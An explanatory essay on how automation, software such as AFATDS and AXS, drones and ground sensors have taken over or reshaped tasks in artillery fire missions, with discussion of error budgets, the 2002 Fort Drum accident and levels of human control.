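# Removing people from artillery: automation and remote control in fire support

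## What a fire mission is and who carries it out

Artillery is the part of an army that fires guns, howitzers, mortars and rockets at targets that are usually kilometres away. Most of its fire is indirect, meaning that the gun crew cannot see the target. Other people have to find the target, work out where to point the barrel and give permission to shoot, so indirect fire depends on a chain of people and the messages that pass between them. Fire support is the help that this chain gives to infantry and tanks. Since the 1960s, machines have taken over some jobs in the chain, and radios, cameras and remote controls have let people do others from further away.

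A fire mission is one complete task for the guns, from the request for fire to the report of its result. The US Army divides this work among three groups: the forward observer, who sees the target; the fire direction centre, which turns the observer's request into settings for the guns; and the gun crews. Other armies divide it differently. A British fire support team can have six members, including signallers, drivers and a controller for aircraft, and it directs air strikes as well as artillery fire.

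### From the sighting to the report

The mission starts with the forward observer, a soldier who may be a few hundred metres or 20 to 30 kilometres from the guns. Traditionally the observer works with a map, a compass, binoculars and a laser rangefinder. The observer watches the ground and sends the fire direction centre a short message in a fixed format, saying where the target is, what it is, what ammunition might suit it, and whether friendly troops are close. The observer does not talk to the gun crews.

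Before the guns fire, other people check the request for danger to friendly troops and aircraft, and a commander or a delegate approves it. This process is called clearance of fires.

The fire direction centre, typically one for each battery of about six guns, has two jobs, one of judgement and one of calculation. The judgement is whether, when and how to engage, which the fire direction officer in the 25th Infantry Division works out from the observer's data, according to a report on Soldier Systems, a military equipment news site. The calculation gives the settings the guns need to fire at a given point. The Army has treated the two jobs as separate pieces of software. DefenseScoop's *Army taking modular, microservice approach to next-generation fires system* describes a plan for three versions of its artillery program, one for fire support, one for "tactical fire direction" (the judgement)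 and one for "technical fire direction" (the calculation).

A fire direction centre calculates the firing data: direction, elevation, propellant charge and fuze setting. Instructors at the US Army's artillery school in Oklahoma developed the idea of the centre in the 1930s, and for decades its staff worked with charts, special protractors and slide rules. Today the centre may be a team with a computer in the back of a truck, as The Gazette found on a visit to a Colorado artillery battalion.

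Directions and elevations are given in mils. A mil is 1/6400 of a circle, and it suits gunners better than the degree because it converts to metres with almost no arithmetic. A circle centred on the gun and passing through a target 10 kilometres away is about 62,800 metres around, and 1/6400 of that is 9.8 metres. An error of 1 mil in direction therefore moves the impact about 10 metres sideways at 10 kilometres, and about 30 metres at 30 kilometres. An error of one degree, which is nearly 18 mils, moves it about 175 metres at 10 kilometres. The effect is the same whether the error occurs in the calculation, over a bad radio link or when the crew turns the barrel. Such an error can happen every time one person reads a number to another, and that risk alone is a reason to consider automation.

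The gun crew receives the settings, loads the shell and the charge, turns and raises the barrel to the ordered angles, and fires. Crews usually move the barrel with hand cranks on towed guns and with hydraulics on self-propelled ones. They don't need to know anything about the target beyond the settings they receive.

In a traditional fire mission, one gun fires first. The observer watches where the shell lands and sends a correction to the fire direction centre, which recalculates, and the gun fires again. Once the shells land close enough to the target, the observer asks for "fire for effect" and all the guns fire. The observer then reports what happened to the target. Because the observer finds the target, corrects the fire and reports the result, a machine that only finds targets does about a third of the observer's job.

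Some fire missions begin with a target from an intelligence database rather than a report from an observer on the ground. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes how a US division handles such a target. A "strike cell" of intelligence and artillery staff vets the target, largely by hand. A second staff group, the Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell, manages the airspace and chooses the kind of weapon. If it chooses artillery, a Fire Control Element picks the unit that is best placed and has the most ammunition. The data then go to the fire direction team that serves the gun. These four groups do their work before the gun crew handles a shell, and a good deal of current automation is aimed at that work.

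The main tool for that work in the US Army has been the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), software that entered service in 1995. Its intended successor is the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), which soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division first used to fire a howitzer in September 2025. AXS is one application in a larger network, Next Generation Command and Control, which is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. In August 2026 Army officials declared the network "ready to scale" (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*), though the general whose division tried it out called it "functional but not optimized".

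| Task | Who traditionally does it | What kind of machine now does it or helps with it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the target and request fire | Forward observer | Drone cameras; handheld devices that send the request as data; software that drafts the request |
| Check for danger to friendly forces and approve | Fire support officer, airspace staff, commander | Digital displays of friendly positions |
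| Decide whether, when and with which guns to fire | Fire direction officer; in a division, several staff groups | Planning software such as AFATDS and AXS |
| Calculate the firing data | Fire direction centre | The same software |
| Load and point the gun | Gun crew | Hydraulic drives; automatic loaders on some weapons |
| Fire | Gun crew | Remote firing controls on some weapons |
| Watch the fall of shot and correct it | Forward observer | Drone cameras |
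| Report the result | Forward observer | Drone cameras; digital messages |

### Four changes that go by one name

People often use the phrase "removing the operator" for four different changes, and evidence about one of them is of little use in judging the others.

In the simplest case, a machine takes over a task from people, and the first such task was calculation. During the 1960s the US Army issued its batteries with the Field Artillery Digital Automatic Computer. In *From Vietnam to the future*, an Army news story (Rogers, 2025), Paige Lanier, who was an artillery officer in Vietnam, recalls that two soldiers could calculate faster than the machine. That is one veteran's memory after more than half a century, but it is a reason not to assume that a machine does a task better than people do. Machines have since become faster than people at this work. At Fort Carson, according to The Gazette,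 AXS converts target information into precise directions for the barrel.

A person can also keep the task but do it from somewhere else. An observer who watches the target through a drone's camera still has to recognise it, request fire and correct the shots, but does not need to be within sight of it. Alexei Hoffman, a former forward observer, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026 that the US Army's manual on observed fire has allowed this since 2017, in a four-sentence passage. Similarly, a gunner can fire an unmanned turret from another part of the vehicle. In both cases a person still does the work, but the distance and the quality of the view change.

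Sometimes fewer people carry out a fire mission even though all the tasks remain. In the summer of 2023, Hoffman watched two Ukrainian soldiers run a fire mission in Zaporizhzhia. One flew the drone. The other, the navigator, followed the drone's picture on one screen and friendly positions on another, checked that no friendly troops were near the target, spoke to the guns by radio, passed a correction and watched the shell land. The mission took ninety seconds. In Afghanistan a decade earlier, Hoffman had done part of the same job alongside a radio operator, a fires cell and an officer who dealt with the infantry's plan. The drone and the tablet made it possible to combine these roles, but the navigator still had to do the checking in his head while handling his other tasks. This is one eyewitness account of one team, so it shows that two people can do the whole job but not how often they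 do it well.

The most contested change is when a machine takes over a decision. In artillery this has happened gradually. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control* (2025) counts AFATDS among the first American attempts to use artificial intelligence on the battlefield. AFATDS uses a rules-based expert system, a program that applies if-then rules people wrote beforehand, so part of the judgement moves from the officer on duty to whoever wrote the rules. Project Shrike, a more recent program from Army Futures Command, automates earlier steps. As Hoffman describes it, a drone feed identifies the target, the software writes the request for fire, and a soldier accepts or rejects the result on a screen. Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division have already used it in training. They still decide whether to approve each request, but they no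 longer make the earlier, less visible decision about which objects in the picture deserve one.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, insist that machines only "execute processes" and never make decisions in a sense that matters to ethics or law. That seems right about responsibility, but in practice an officer now receives a machine's answer to a question that officers used to settle themselves.

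Real equipment combines these changes. A handheld device that lets the observer send a digital request, such as the one in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Artillery Soldiers Test Updates to Advanced High-Tech Targeting Systems*, takes over the radio operator's work of passing on the message, but the same people still make every judgement. A drone feed lets the observer move back. Software that recognises vehicles also takes over some of the judgement, possibly on the same handheld device.

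### Levels of automation, one task at a time

Engineers use the word automation more narrowly than generals do. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines it as a device independently performing a function that a human used to perform. By that definition, neither the distant observer nor the overworked navigator is an example of automation, because both still perform their functions, though new machines may help or hinder them.

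Where a machine does take over, it can take over a little or a lot. The standard way of describing how much comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide the work of any human-machine system into four classes of function, and each has an obvious counterpart in a fire mission:

- information acquisition: seeing the target and watching where the shells land
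- information analysis: turning what the observer saw into a location, and the location into firing data
- decision and action selection: choosing whether to fire, when, and with which guns
- action implementation: loading, pointing and firing

Within each class, automation can range from fully manual to fully automatic. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) summarises the usual ten-step scale, which runs from 1, where the human makes every decision, to 10, where the computer does. In the lower and middle part of the scale, roughly as *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) words it, the computer at successive steps suggests alternatives, narrows them down, and offers a single one. At the next step, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Above that, it gives the operator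 a limited time to refuse, and one step higher it acts first and informs the operator afterwards.

Project Shrike's accept-or-reject screen is at about the fifth step, action on approval. The sixth step is action unless somebody objects, which is how American fire direction centres already work among themselves. A higher centre listens to the missions of the units below it, and a mission goes ahead if the higher centre says nothing. A software veto system would copy this arrangement, except that a machine would wait for the objection.

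The scale is not useful for describing a whole weapon, because an average across tasks may not describe any of them. When the 4th Infantry Division fired a howitzer with AXS in September 2025, a test version of the software did the calculation automatically. The howitzer was a towed M777, and its crew had to dig two titanium spades into the ground to hold it steady. Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025) reports that the crew fired it by pulling a lanyard, or cord. Analysis was almost fully automatic, but the last step of implementation was as manual as it was in Vietnam. Official language has the same problem. Breaking Defense describes AFATDS as giving "fully automated support" to the planning and conduct of fire, but the same article describes a target being passed by hand through the division's staff.

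There is also a legal and moral reason for this habit. Lundgren and Wood define an autonomous weapon, at its most basic, as a machine-based weapon that, once switched on, can identify, select and engage targets without further human input. Automatic loading, however advanced, does not make a howitzer an autonomous weapon under this definition. For a more detailed description, they want both the level of autonomy and the functions that have it specified, because the same level can be harmless in one function and alarming in another. For example, a machine that keeps tracking a target identified by a person worries them much less than one that finds a target and hands it to a person to track.

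The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that the levels of automation had been "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning future systems, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes that conclusion with approval. Critics complain that the scale encourages people to treat a higher level as an improvement, as if step 8 were simply a better product than step 5. That is a fair objection to using the scale as a plan, but a weaker one to using it to describe one task on one system. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a level by its effect on the performance of the people involved, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action; they did not present the top of the scale as the goal.

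They also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. In Project Shrike, for example, the soldier no longer has to compose a request but must now judge one that software composed. Hoffman writes that no Army publication specifies what that soldier must know or be qualified to judge.

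## Automating gun location, weather data and firing calculations

A gun crew that cannot see its target has to calculate where to aim. An observer supplies the target's location, which may contain errors. The rest of the calculation depends on four facts: where the gun is, which way its barrel points, how fast the shell leaves the barrel, and the condition of the air the shell passes through. For most of the twentieth century, surveyors, weather-balloon crews and soldiers with charts worked these out by hand. Machines have been taking over this work for more than sixty years, long enough that some of their failures are well known.

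### What the calculation needs

An error in the gun's position shifts the point of impact by about the same distance, so if the gun stands 100 metres east of the point entered in the computer, the shell lands about 100 metres east of the target. Altitude also matters, because a shell coming down at a slant reaches high ground sooner than low ground. The miss caused by an error in orientation grows with distance, so a crew that knows its position perfectly can still miss badly if it is slightly wrong about where north is.

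Muzzle velocity, the speed at which the shell leaves the barrel, differs from gun to gun and from day to day. A worn barrel lets gas escape past the shell, and warm propellant burns faster than cold. Without air resistance, range would rise with the square of the speed, so a shell fired 1 percent too fast would fly about 2 percent too far, or 200 metres at a range of 10 kilometres. Air resistance reduces this error, but gunners still can't ignore it. Many modern guns carry a small radar that measures the speed of each shell, and the computer uses the measurements for later shots.

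Weather is the hardest of the four to measure. A shell fired at a distant target can climb several kilometres, through winds that blow in different directions at different heights, and dense air slows it more than thin air does. A thermometer and wind gauge beside the gun measure only the first few metres of air the shell passes through.

Gunners traditionally start from an imaginary shot under standard conditions and correct it for the real ones. *MCWP 3-16.4*, a U.S. Marine Corps gunnery manual, lists the standard conditions. The air is at 59 degrees Fahrenheit (15 Celsius), its density is 1,225 grams per cubic metre, and there is no wind. The gun and the target are at the same altitude, and the Earth does not rotate. The propellant is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit, the shell leaves the gun at exactly the speed in the printed tables, and its spin does not make it drift sideways. No real shot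 meets all these conditions, so a person or machine has to calculate a correction for each difference.

### How independent errors combine

None of the four facts is ever exactly right. Improving whichever is easiest to improve can waste money because of how their errors combine.

Take an invented gun whose shells land long or short for three reasons. The typical error from weather is 80 metres, from muzzle velocity 60 metres, and from the gun's position 10 metres. Added together they make 150 metres, but all three seldom push the shell the same way at once. If the errors are independent, so that the size of one gives no clue to the others, the typical combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

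√(80² + 60² + 10²) = √10,100 ≈ 100.5 metres

Independent errors combine like distances walked at right angles. Somebody who walks 80 metres north and then 60 metres east ends up 100 metres from the start after walking 140 metres.

| Invented case | Weather | Muzzle velocity | Gun position | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 80 m | 60 m | 10 m | 100.5 m |
| Perfect gun position | 80 m | 60 m | 0 m | 100.0 m |
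| Weather error halved | 40 m | 60 m | 10 m | 72.8 m |

A navigation unit that removed all position error would reduce the total error by only half a metre. Halving the weather error would reduce the total by nearly 28 metres, even though 40 metres of weather error would remain. The errors are squared before they are added, so the largest one dominates. In this example, position error accounts for only 1 percent of the sum of the squares.

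The formula describes how far a single shot is likely to miss, but it does not account for errors that guns in a battery share. If six guns use the same incorrect wind data, all six miss to the same side, and firing more shells does not correct the error. Differences in speed from one shell to the next, however, tend to average out. Automation makes shared errors more likely, because one computer and one weather message may now serve guns that separate teams once served.

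An observer can watch the first shell land and send a correction, whatever caused the miss. But correcting takes time, and the first shell warns the people at the target, who can take cover or drive away before the rest arrive. It also requires a person or camera able to see where the shell lands. Armies spend so much on survey and weather data so that all the guns can fire for effect without that trial shot.

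### From survey parties to navigation units

To locate a gun, a survey party started from a point with recorded coordinates and measured angles and distances, leg by leg, to the gun's planned position. The party also gave the gun a reference direction. This survey put guns, observers and radars on one common grid, so errors in the map did not affect their positions relative to one another. Field Artillery, the professional bulletin of the American artillery, still carried an article on the common survey grid in 2003, well after satellite receivers had become ordinary equipment.

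The method was slow, and the guns could not easily move faster than the surveyors. Navigation equipment on the gun removes that limit. An inertial unit uses gyroscopes to sense turning and accelerometers to sense changes in speed. It starts from a known point and adds up every movement to track the gun's position. Small errors also add up, so the estimate drifts until somebody corrects it against a known point.

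Unlike an inertial unit, a satellite receiver works out each position afresh from the signals of several satellites, so its errors don't build up as the gun drives. But a single receiver standing still gives only a position, and the gun also needs a direction. A sensitive gyroscope can find north from the Earth's rotation, and two receivers some distance apart can also supply a direction. Designers therefore combine the two technologies, using satellite signals to correct the inertial unit's drift and the inertial unit to supply orientation and track position when the signal is lost.

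This is automation in the strict sense, because the unit does the surveyors' work. A common grid is still necessary, and somebody still has to notice when the unit's starting point was wrong.

### From balloons to weather models

Weather crews sent up balloons carrying instruments that radioed back temperature, pressure and humidity. The crews tracked each balloon's drift to work out the wind at each height. They turned the readings into a message describing the atmosphere layer by layer, which the fire direction centre used to correct the firing data. The system is limited because a balloon measures one column of air at one time, while the shell flies later and may pass over a ridge or into a valley the balloon never crossed.

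A weather model can fill gaps in weather observations. In a system that the US Army was developing around 2002, the software could read six types of weather file. It placed the observations on a grid, ran a forecast model of the local air, and then wrote messages for the artillery's computers. One message described the low-level air around the target, where wind affects the smaller munitions that some shells release overhead.

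In *Effects on SADARM Trajectory Simulations With Local RAOBs and BFM Data*, Jameson, Luces and Knapp (2002) tested whether weather data from a computer model was as good as data from standard battlefield balloons. They used live firings of SADARM at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. SADARM was a shell that released munitions to seek out armoured vehicles. They ran a trajectory simulation of the shots with each set of weather data and compared the predicted impacts with the real ones. Because only the weather data changed between runs, it alone accounts for the difference between the two predictions. However, firings at one desert range cannot settle how a model performs over mountains or a coast.

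According to StrategyPage's *Artillery* (2003), an article on a military news site, American gunners in the mountains of Afghanistan found the air thinner than they expected even at those altitudes. Their weather platoon could have measured the difference, but it was back in the United States. Shells were landing several hundred metres off at ranges of about 10 kilometres. The US Air Force also needs to know air density and wind, so the gunners solved the problem by getting its weather data over a classified military network. StrategyPage is not a strong source for exact distances, but the use of Air Force data is better supported, because *Field Artillery* ran an article on its use in Afghanistan at about the same time.

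In the terms of the invented example, these guns had a weather error several times larger than all their other errors combined, so a better navigation unit would have made no visible difference. The solution was only partly automation, because Air Force specialists elsewhere were doing the work that the weather platoon would have done, though for another purpose. A network made their results available to the guns. Any saving in artillery soldiers therefore depends on another service's staff and on a working connection.

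### From charts to computers

Coastal artillery automated its firing calculations before field artillery did. By 1940 the US Army had a device that continuously computed firing data for two large coastal guns standing no more than 1,000 feet apart. A later version, which Bell Labs built with vacuum tubes, corrected for wind, drift, the Earth's rotation, muzzle velocity, air density and differences in height, much the same factors that the Marine Corps still lists. Coastal guns suited early automation because they stayed in place, so surveyors had to locate them only once, and because they fired at moving ships, which left little time for slide rules.

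Computers for field guns had to be mobile because the guns were. Gunners working manually also made enough mistakes for the Army to study them during the Second World War. Hatch and Horvath, two officers at an Army medical research laboratory, watched gunners at a training centre to define "the problem of errors" and plan ways of reducing them.

The Field Artillery Digital Automatic Computer (FADAC) reached the Army in 1960. It weighed about 200 pounds (90 kilograms) and contained roughly 1,600 transistors and 9,000 diodes. It did only the technical job of computing firing data, so the veteran who remembers two soldiers beating it was comparing them with the computer at that task alone.

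TACFIRE, short for Tactical Fire Direction System, handled the messages and plans that pass between headquarters and linked observers' digital message devices, artillery radars and command posts. It used a mainframe computer, housed in mobile shelters at battalion and division level. The last units received it in 1987, and the Army began to replace it in 1994. Meanwhile, the batteries replaced FADAC with the Battery Computer System, which was small enough to fit in a Humvee.

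AFATDS then replaced both the Battery Computer System, which did the firing calculations, and the successors of TACFIRE, which handled tactical fire direction.

| US system | Dates | What it did | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADAC | From 1960 | Calculated firing data | Transistor computer of about 90 kg |
| TACFIRE | Last deliveries 1987; replacement from 1994 | Passed messages and helped plan fire | Mainframes in mobile shelters |
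| Battery Computer System | Replaced FADAC | Calculated firing data | Computer that fitted in a Humvee |
| AFATDS | From 1995 | Both | Workstations, later laptops |
| AXS | First live howitzer shot in September 2025 | Both | Application on a wider network |

The Army did not get the benefits of automation as soon as the equipment arrived. Field Artillery (1996) said, when AFATDS was already on its way to units, that realising the potential of automated systems would take time and collective effort. Five and a half years later the work was still unfinished. The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2002) said that completing Version 10 would automate "all required functionality, as currently defined". This wording left room for the requirements to grow, which they later did.

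*The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System Proves Successful in Battle* (Palmer, 2004) reported that AFATDS by then exchanged data with more than 50 other digital systems. Raytheon, which developed AFATDS, released it in increments and tested each one while the underlying hardware kept changing. The article is favourable to the system, as its title suggests, but it illustrates the engineering problem well. At every connection between systems, two programs can handle a format, a unit or a missing value differently.

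Software also allowed the Army to change its equipment during a war. When troops in Iraq in 2003 wanted to send AFATDS data over a particular high-frequency radio, they received a software package within two weeks, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Soldiers loaded such updates from a compact disc. Nobody could have altered FADAC in the field that quickly. By 2003 the magazine that had once printed articles about charts was printing a telephone number for a "Tactical Software Hotline". But a battery that installs new software during a campaign has less time to learn how it behaves.

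*The NATO Armaments Ballistic Kernel*, a briefing from June 2002, describes common software for predicting a shell's flight within a fire-control system. Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Turkey, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States were taking part. Poland was an observer, and Greece and Spain were waiting to join. Each country can build the kernel into its own fire-control system, with its own screens and procedures. One layer of the software holds the equations of motion, and another repeats the calculation until the predicted impact meets the target.

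Because eleven countries share the kernel, they don't each have to write and test the same equations, but an error in the shared code would reach all of them. If two allied batteries get the same answer from the same kernel, their results are not independent checks.

### What happened to the soldiers' jobs

Three kinds of specialist lost tasks to these machines, to different degrees. Equipment on the gun took over almost all of the surveyors' measuring. The weather crews' work passed partly to models and partly to people in other organisations, who make the observations the models still need. Fire direction specialists no longer calculate by hand, but they still enter and check data and manage missions.

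Automating a task is weak evidence that an army abolished the job. An army can keep the job title but change the work, merge two jobs, or cut posts for reasons unrelated to technology. Personnel orders, not equipment histories, would show which of these jobs the US Army formally merged or abolished, and when. In the Afghan episode, for example, the weather platoon was absent because the Army had left it at home, not because automation had replaced it.

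### Wrong entries and default values

A computer makes far fewer arithmetic errors than a tired soldier with a slide rule, but its answer depends on the data that people or other machines enter. Programmers can make software reject impossible values, such as a direction greater than a full circle, but plausible errors are much harder to catch. If an operator enters the grid reference of the wrong hill, the software cannot detect the mistake from the number alone.

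Default values, which software uses when nobody enters a value, are a special case of this problem. Zero is a common default, but it is dangerous for altitude because it is also a real altitude, sea level. An operator who sees a zero cannot tell whether a colleague measured the altitude or forgot to enter one. A safer design keeps an empty field visibly empty and blocks the calculation until somebody fills it in. This can delay an urgent mission, which is presumably why designers are tempted to use defaults.

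Other fields have had similar accidents. *Illustrative Risks to the Public* (Neumann, 2015), a catalogue of computer-related failures, lists a Boeing 747 freighter that crashed on take-off in Nova Scotia, killing all seven people aboard, after the crew used data from the previous flight. Those data had presumably been sensible for the earlier flight, which makes this kind of error hard to notice.

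In December 2001, an American bomb killed three US soldiers and a number of their Afghan allies. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) attributes this to an operator's error with a handheld satellite receiver. An Air Force controller had calculated a target's location in degrees, minutes and seconds for one group of aircraft, then calculated it again a few minutes later in decimal fractions of a degree. This was an air strike, but artillery observers use the same kind of receiver. The device could give a precise position in either format, but that did not prevent the operator from making a mistake.

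Better calculations cannot prevent mistakes in the physical work at the gun. *Reunion gives some Soldiers closure* (Crawley, 2009) describes an accident on 27 September 1989 at Fort Sill, the home of the artillery school. A round fired with too much propellant from a distant training area struck a battery of trainees, killing three of them and a drill sergeant and injuring about two dozen others. A computer calculates the elevation for a particular charge, so if the gun fires a larger one, the shell lands in the wrong place even when the elevation is set correctly.

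### The Fort Drum accident

The accident that people most often connect with fire-control software happened at Fort Drum, an Army post in northern New York, on 20 March 2002. At 7:20 in the morning, two 105 mm high-explosive shells from a howitzer on a training exercise exploded near soldiers of the 110th Military Intelligence Battalion, who were eating breakfast by a mess tent. Associated Press' *Training accident kills one soldier, injures 14 others* reported that the soldiers were about 200 yards from the edge of a 90-square-mile target area and about three miles from the gun.

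Private First Class William Hamm died in the explosion, and Staff Sergeant Eric Hall, a linguist, died that night. Thirteen other soldiers were wounded. The shells landed about a mile and a half (2.4 kilometres) short of their target, according to AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent*, a local news report from the following day. The Los Angeles Times (2003) gave the same casualty count a year later.

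A gross error, for example in a location, an angle, a charge or an altitude, almost certainly caused the miss at Fort Drum. Ordinary variations in wind, propellant or barrel wear are too small to explain it. In Afghanistan, shells that flew about 10 kilometres through unmeasured air landed several hundred metres off. The Fort Drum miss was several times larger, over what was probably a shorter distance.

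The accident is usually blamed on the altitude. In a one-line entry in his catalogue, Neumann blames AFATDS for killing soldiers in a training incident because an unspecified altitude defaulted to zero. The entry gives no location, but it cites the 27 June 2002 issue of the RISKS Forum (2002), an online digest about computer failures that Neumann moderates. The timing suggests that the entry is probably about Fort Drum. But the issue appeared only fourteen weeks after the accident, and the Defense Department had said that the investigators would probably need six to nine months. The digest's report may have been based on an early finding or a rumour. Neumann warns that some of the incidents in his list need further study.

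It is also doubtful that a default altitude of zero alone explains how far short the shells fell. Fort Drum lies roughly 200 metres above sea level. If a program places the target at sea level, the gun in effect aims at a point 200 metres underground and the shell strikes the surface early, which would explain why the shells fell short. But for this alone to make them fall 2.4 kilometres short, they would have to descend at an angle of about 5 degrees, losing just 200 metres of height over the last 2.4 kilometres. Howitzer shells usually come down more steeply, so either these flew on an unusually flat path or something else also went wrong. If the gun's altitude defaulted to zero instead, the shells should have flown too far.

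The software may still have been at fault, but a catalogue entry without a place name is too little evidence to establish a cause. Articles that present the Fort Drum deaths as a proven case of a bad software default overstate the evidence. Settling the question would require the Army's own investigation report.

Whatever the cause, the accident is relevant to how armies check firing data. A second person or computer can work out the same mission so that the answers can be compared. This catches slips in arithmetic and typing, but not a wrong input used in both calculations, because the answers will still agree. Someone has to check the altitude against a separate source, such as a map, and must still be paying attention after hundreds of correct answers.

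### Jammed signals and forgotten skills

Satellite navigation can be jammed or spoofed, unlike surveying with tapes and theodolites. The signals come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up and are very faint when they arrive, so a much closer transmitter on the same frequencies can drown them out (jamming). It can also send false signals that lead the receiver to a wrong position (spoofing). A gun crew will usually notice jamming, because the receiver stops giving a position. Spoofing can be worse, because the receiver keeps giving a position that looks normal.

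The problem was known when armies came to rely on these receivers. An entry in Neumann's catalogue from before April 2002 refers to a US Department of Transportation report on the vulnerability of the American satellite system GPS and the growing dependence on it.

If a gun loses its satellite signal, an inertial unit can track its movement from the last good position, but the estimate drifts over time. If the position error in the invented example grows from 10 metres to 100, the combined error becomes √(80² + 60² + 100²), or about 141 metres. Position error, which hardly affected the total before, is now the largest part of it. A crew can correct the drift by returning to a point with known coordinates, but somebody must have surveyed that point beforehand, which is a good reason for an army to keep some surveying ability after its guns can locate themselves.

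Skills that nobody uses are difficult to keep. Neumann's list also includes a debate in the late 1990s over the US Navy's decision to stop teaching its officers to navigate by the stars. Artillery has the same dilemma with charts and slide rules. Practising with them takes time from other training, and soldiers may go through a whole career without needing them. If they do need them, it will be because the computer has failed or the enemy is jamming it, when a half-learned method will be hard to remember.

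People who have worked out many missions by hand develop a sense of what a reasonable answer looks like. This is a second argument for teaching the manual method, and I think it is the stronger one, though easy to overlook.

A soldier with a sense of what the settings should be might question one that sends a shell a mile and a half short more readily than a soldier who has only ever read settings off a screen and has less to compare it with. A second computer is a cheaper defence against equipment failure, but it doesn't improve the soldier's judgement.

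### Replacements up to 2026

Recent work on AFATDS has concentrated on the operator. On 16 July 2024, soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division Artillery tested how smoothly and quickly they could use an upgraded version at Fort Drum. The 2002 accident involved the same division and post. The U.S. Army's *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade* quotes Pam Savage-Knepshield, an engineer who studies how soldiers use the system. She wanted operators to "focus on their job and not the buttonology". Operators should make fewer slips if they have fewer steps to remember, but a simpler screen can also hide more of the inputs. If it hides the altitude, the operator cannot see that it is missing.

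With AXS, the Army also plans to split the tactical and technical work, which AFATDS had merged, into separate pieces of software. A team could then improve the planning tools without touching the ballistic calculation, which changes little because the physics doesn't change. The pieces still have to exchange positions, altitudes and weather data, so developers must again decide how to treat missing values in each exchange.

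Britain is also renewing its equipment. In *BAE Systems roll out a digital upgrade for indirect fires*, Hill (2026) reported in June that the company was developing a new digital capability for the British armed forces. The product is still in development, so the announcement is evidence of what the company intends to supply, but not yet of how well gunners will be able to use it.

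## Drones and unattended sensors in place of forward observers

However good the calculation, the shell goes to the place the observer reported. Target location error is the distance between a target's actual and reported positions, and better weather data or a newer navigation unit does nothing to reduce it. Misidentifying the target can be worse, because accurate guns then hit the wrong thing. Since the 1960s, armies have tried to locate and identify targets without putting a soldier within sight of them. Early attempts relied on unattended sensors, which are microphones and vibration detectors left on the ground. Armies now mostly use cameras on drones.

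### What an observer contributes besides eyesight

An observer who sees a truck on a road has to decide whose it is before requesting fire. Markings and the type of vehicle help, but so does knowledge that no single picture contains, such as where the truck came from or whether it delivers bread to the village every morning. A drone camera can supply much of the visual information, sometimes better than binoculars because the pilot can move it to get another angle, but a person or software still has to interpret the images.

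The observer also has to consider who else is nearby. An observer who moves with an infantry company knows roughly where its platoons are and hears on the radio when one of them moves, while a camera shows only what is in its frame. Hoffman, writing for the Modern War Institute, lists things that a drone operator can't see: the neighbouring battalion's plan, helicopters that took off twenty minutes ago, a reconnaissance team that moved without reporting it, and artillery already firing into the next grid square. A digital map can fill some of these gaps if people keep it up to date. Civilians are harder to track because no army has a map showing where they all are. A drone may show people in a street, but from above, a house with a family sheltering in the cellar looks much like an empty one.

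Drones work best for correcting fire. To correct a shot, the observer needs to see both the target and the explosion, and an overhead camera can show them together without a ridge or a line of trees blocking the view. A microphone on the ground can also detect the explosion, but that is little help in correcting fire if the target is silent.

It can be hard to assess the result of artillery fire, because a vehicle that has stopped may be wrecked, slightly damaged or only temporarily abandoned. A drone can watch for longer than a soldier who may have to leave a hilltop in a hurry, and it can also view the target from the other side. It can't show the inside of a bunker, so a commander has to infer from what the people inside do next whether they can still fight.

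### What the sensors detect

Every sensor detects some physical effect, such as light, heat, sound or vibration, and a person or program infers the target from it. This inference involves more guesswork when the sensor provides less information.

Counter-battery radar supports fire against enemy artillery by detecting shells in flight and estimating where they came from. Forward observers can't do this for guns far behind the front. But the radar detects only shells, so it detects nothing until the enemy fires, and it can't show whether the gun has since moved or who lives near the firing position.

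Acoustic and seismic ground sensors detect sound and ground vibration, so they can work at night, in fog and under trees, where cameras do badly. Their great weakness is identifying what they detect. A farmer's truck and an army truck of the same model shake the ground in the same way, so even better electronics can't tell them apart by vibration.

| Sensor | What it detects | What it cannot identify | What makes it fail |
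|---|---|---|---|
| Drone camera | Light or heat from whatever is in the frame | People's allegiance or intentions; anything under cover or outside the frame | Foliage, cloud, smoke, decoys, a jammed radio link, loss of the drone |
| Counter-battery radar | Shells in flight | Who or what is near the gun | Silent guns, hills in the way, jamming, attacks on the radar, whose transmissions reveal it |
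| Acoustic ground sensor | Engines, voices, gunfire | Whose engine it is | Other noise, recordings, flat batteries, poor placement |
| Seismic ground sensor | Vibration from vehicles and footsteps | Friend, enemy, civilian or, often, animal | Thunder, rain, earth tremors, flat batteries, poor placement |

Using several sensors together helps. For instance, a ground sensor may detect vibration on a road but cannot show what caused it, so somebody sends a drone, and the person watching its camera feed identifies the target.

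### Igloo White

The United States tested remote detection on a very large scale in southern Laos from late 1967 to 1972. North Vietnam was moving soldiers and supplies to the war in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths under the jungle canopy. Laos was officially neutral, so American ground troops could not enter in large numbers, and the US Air Force dropped sensors along the trail instead. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* describes how an aircraft circling overhead relayed the sensors' signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, which interpreted them and passed targets to commanders. Commanders mostly responded with air strikes, but these required the same information about a target that gunners need.

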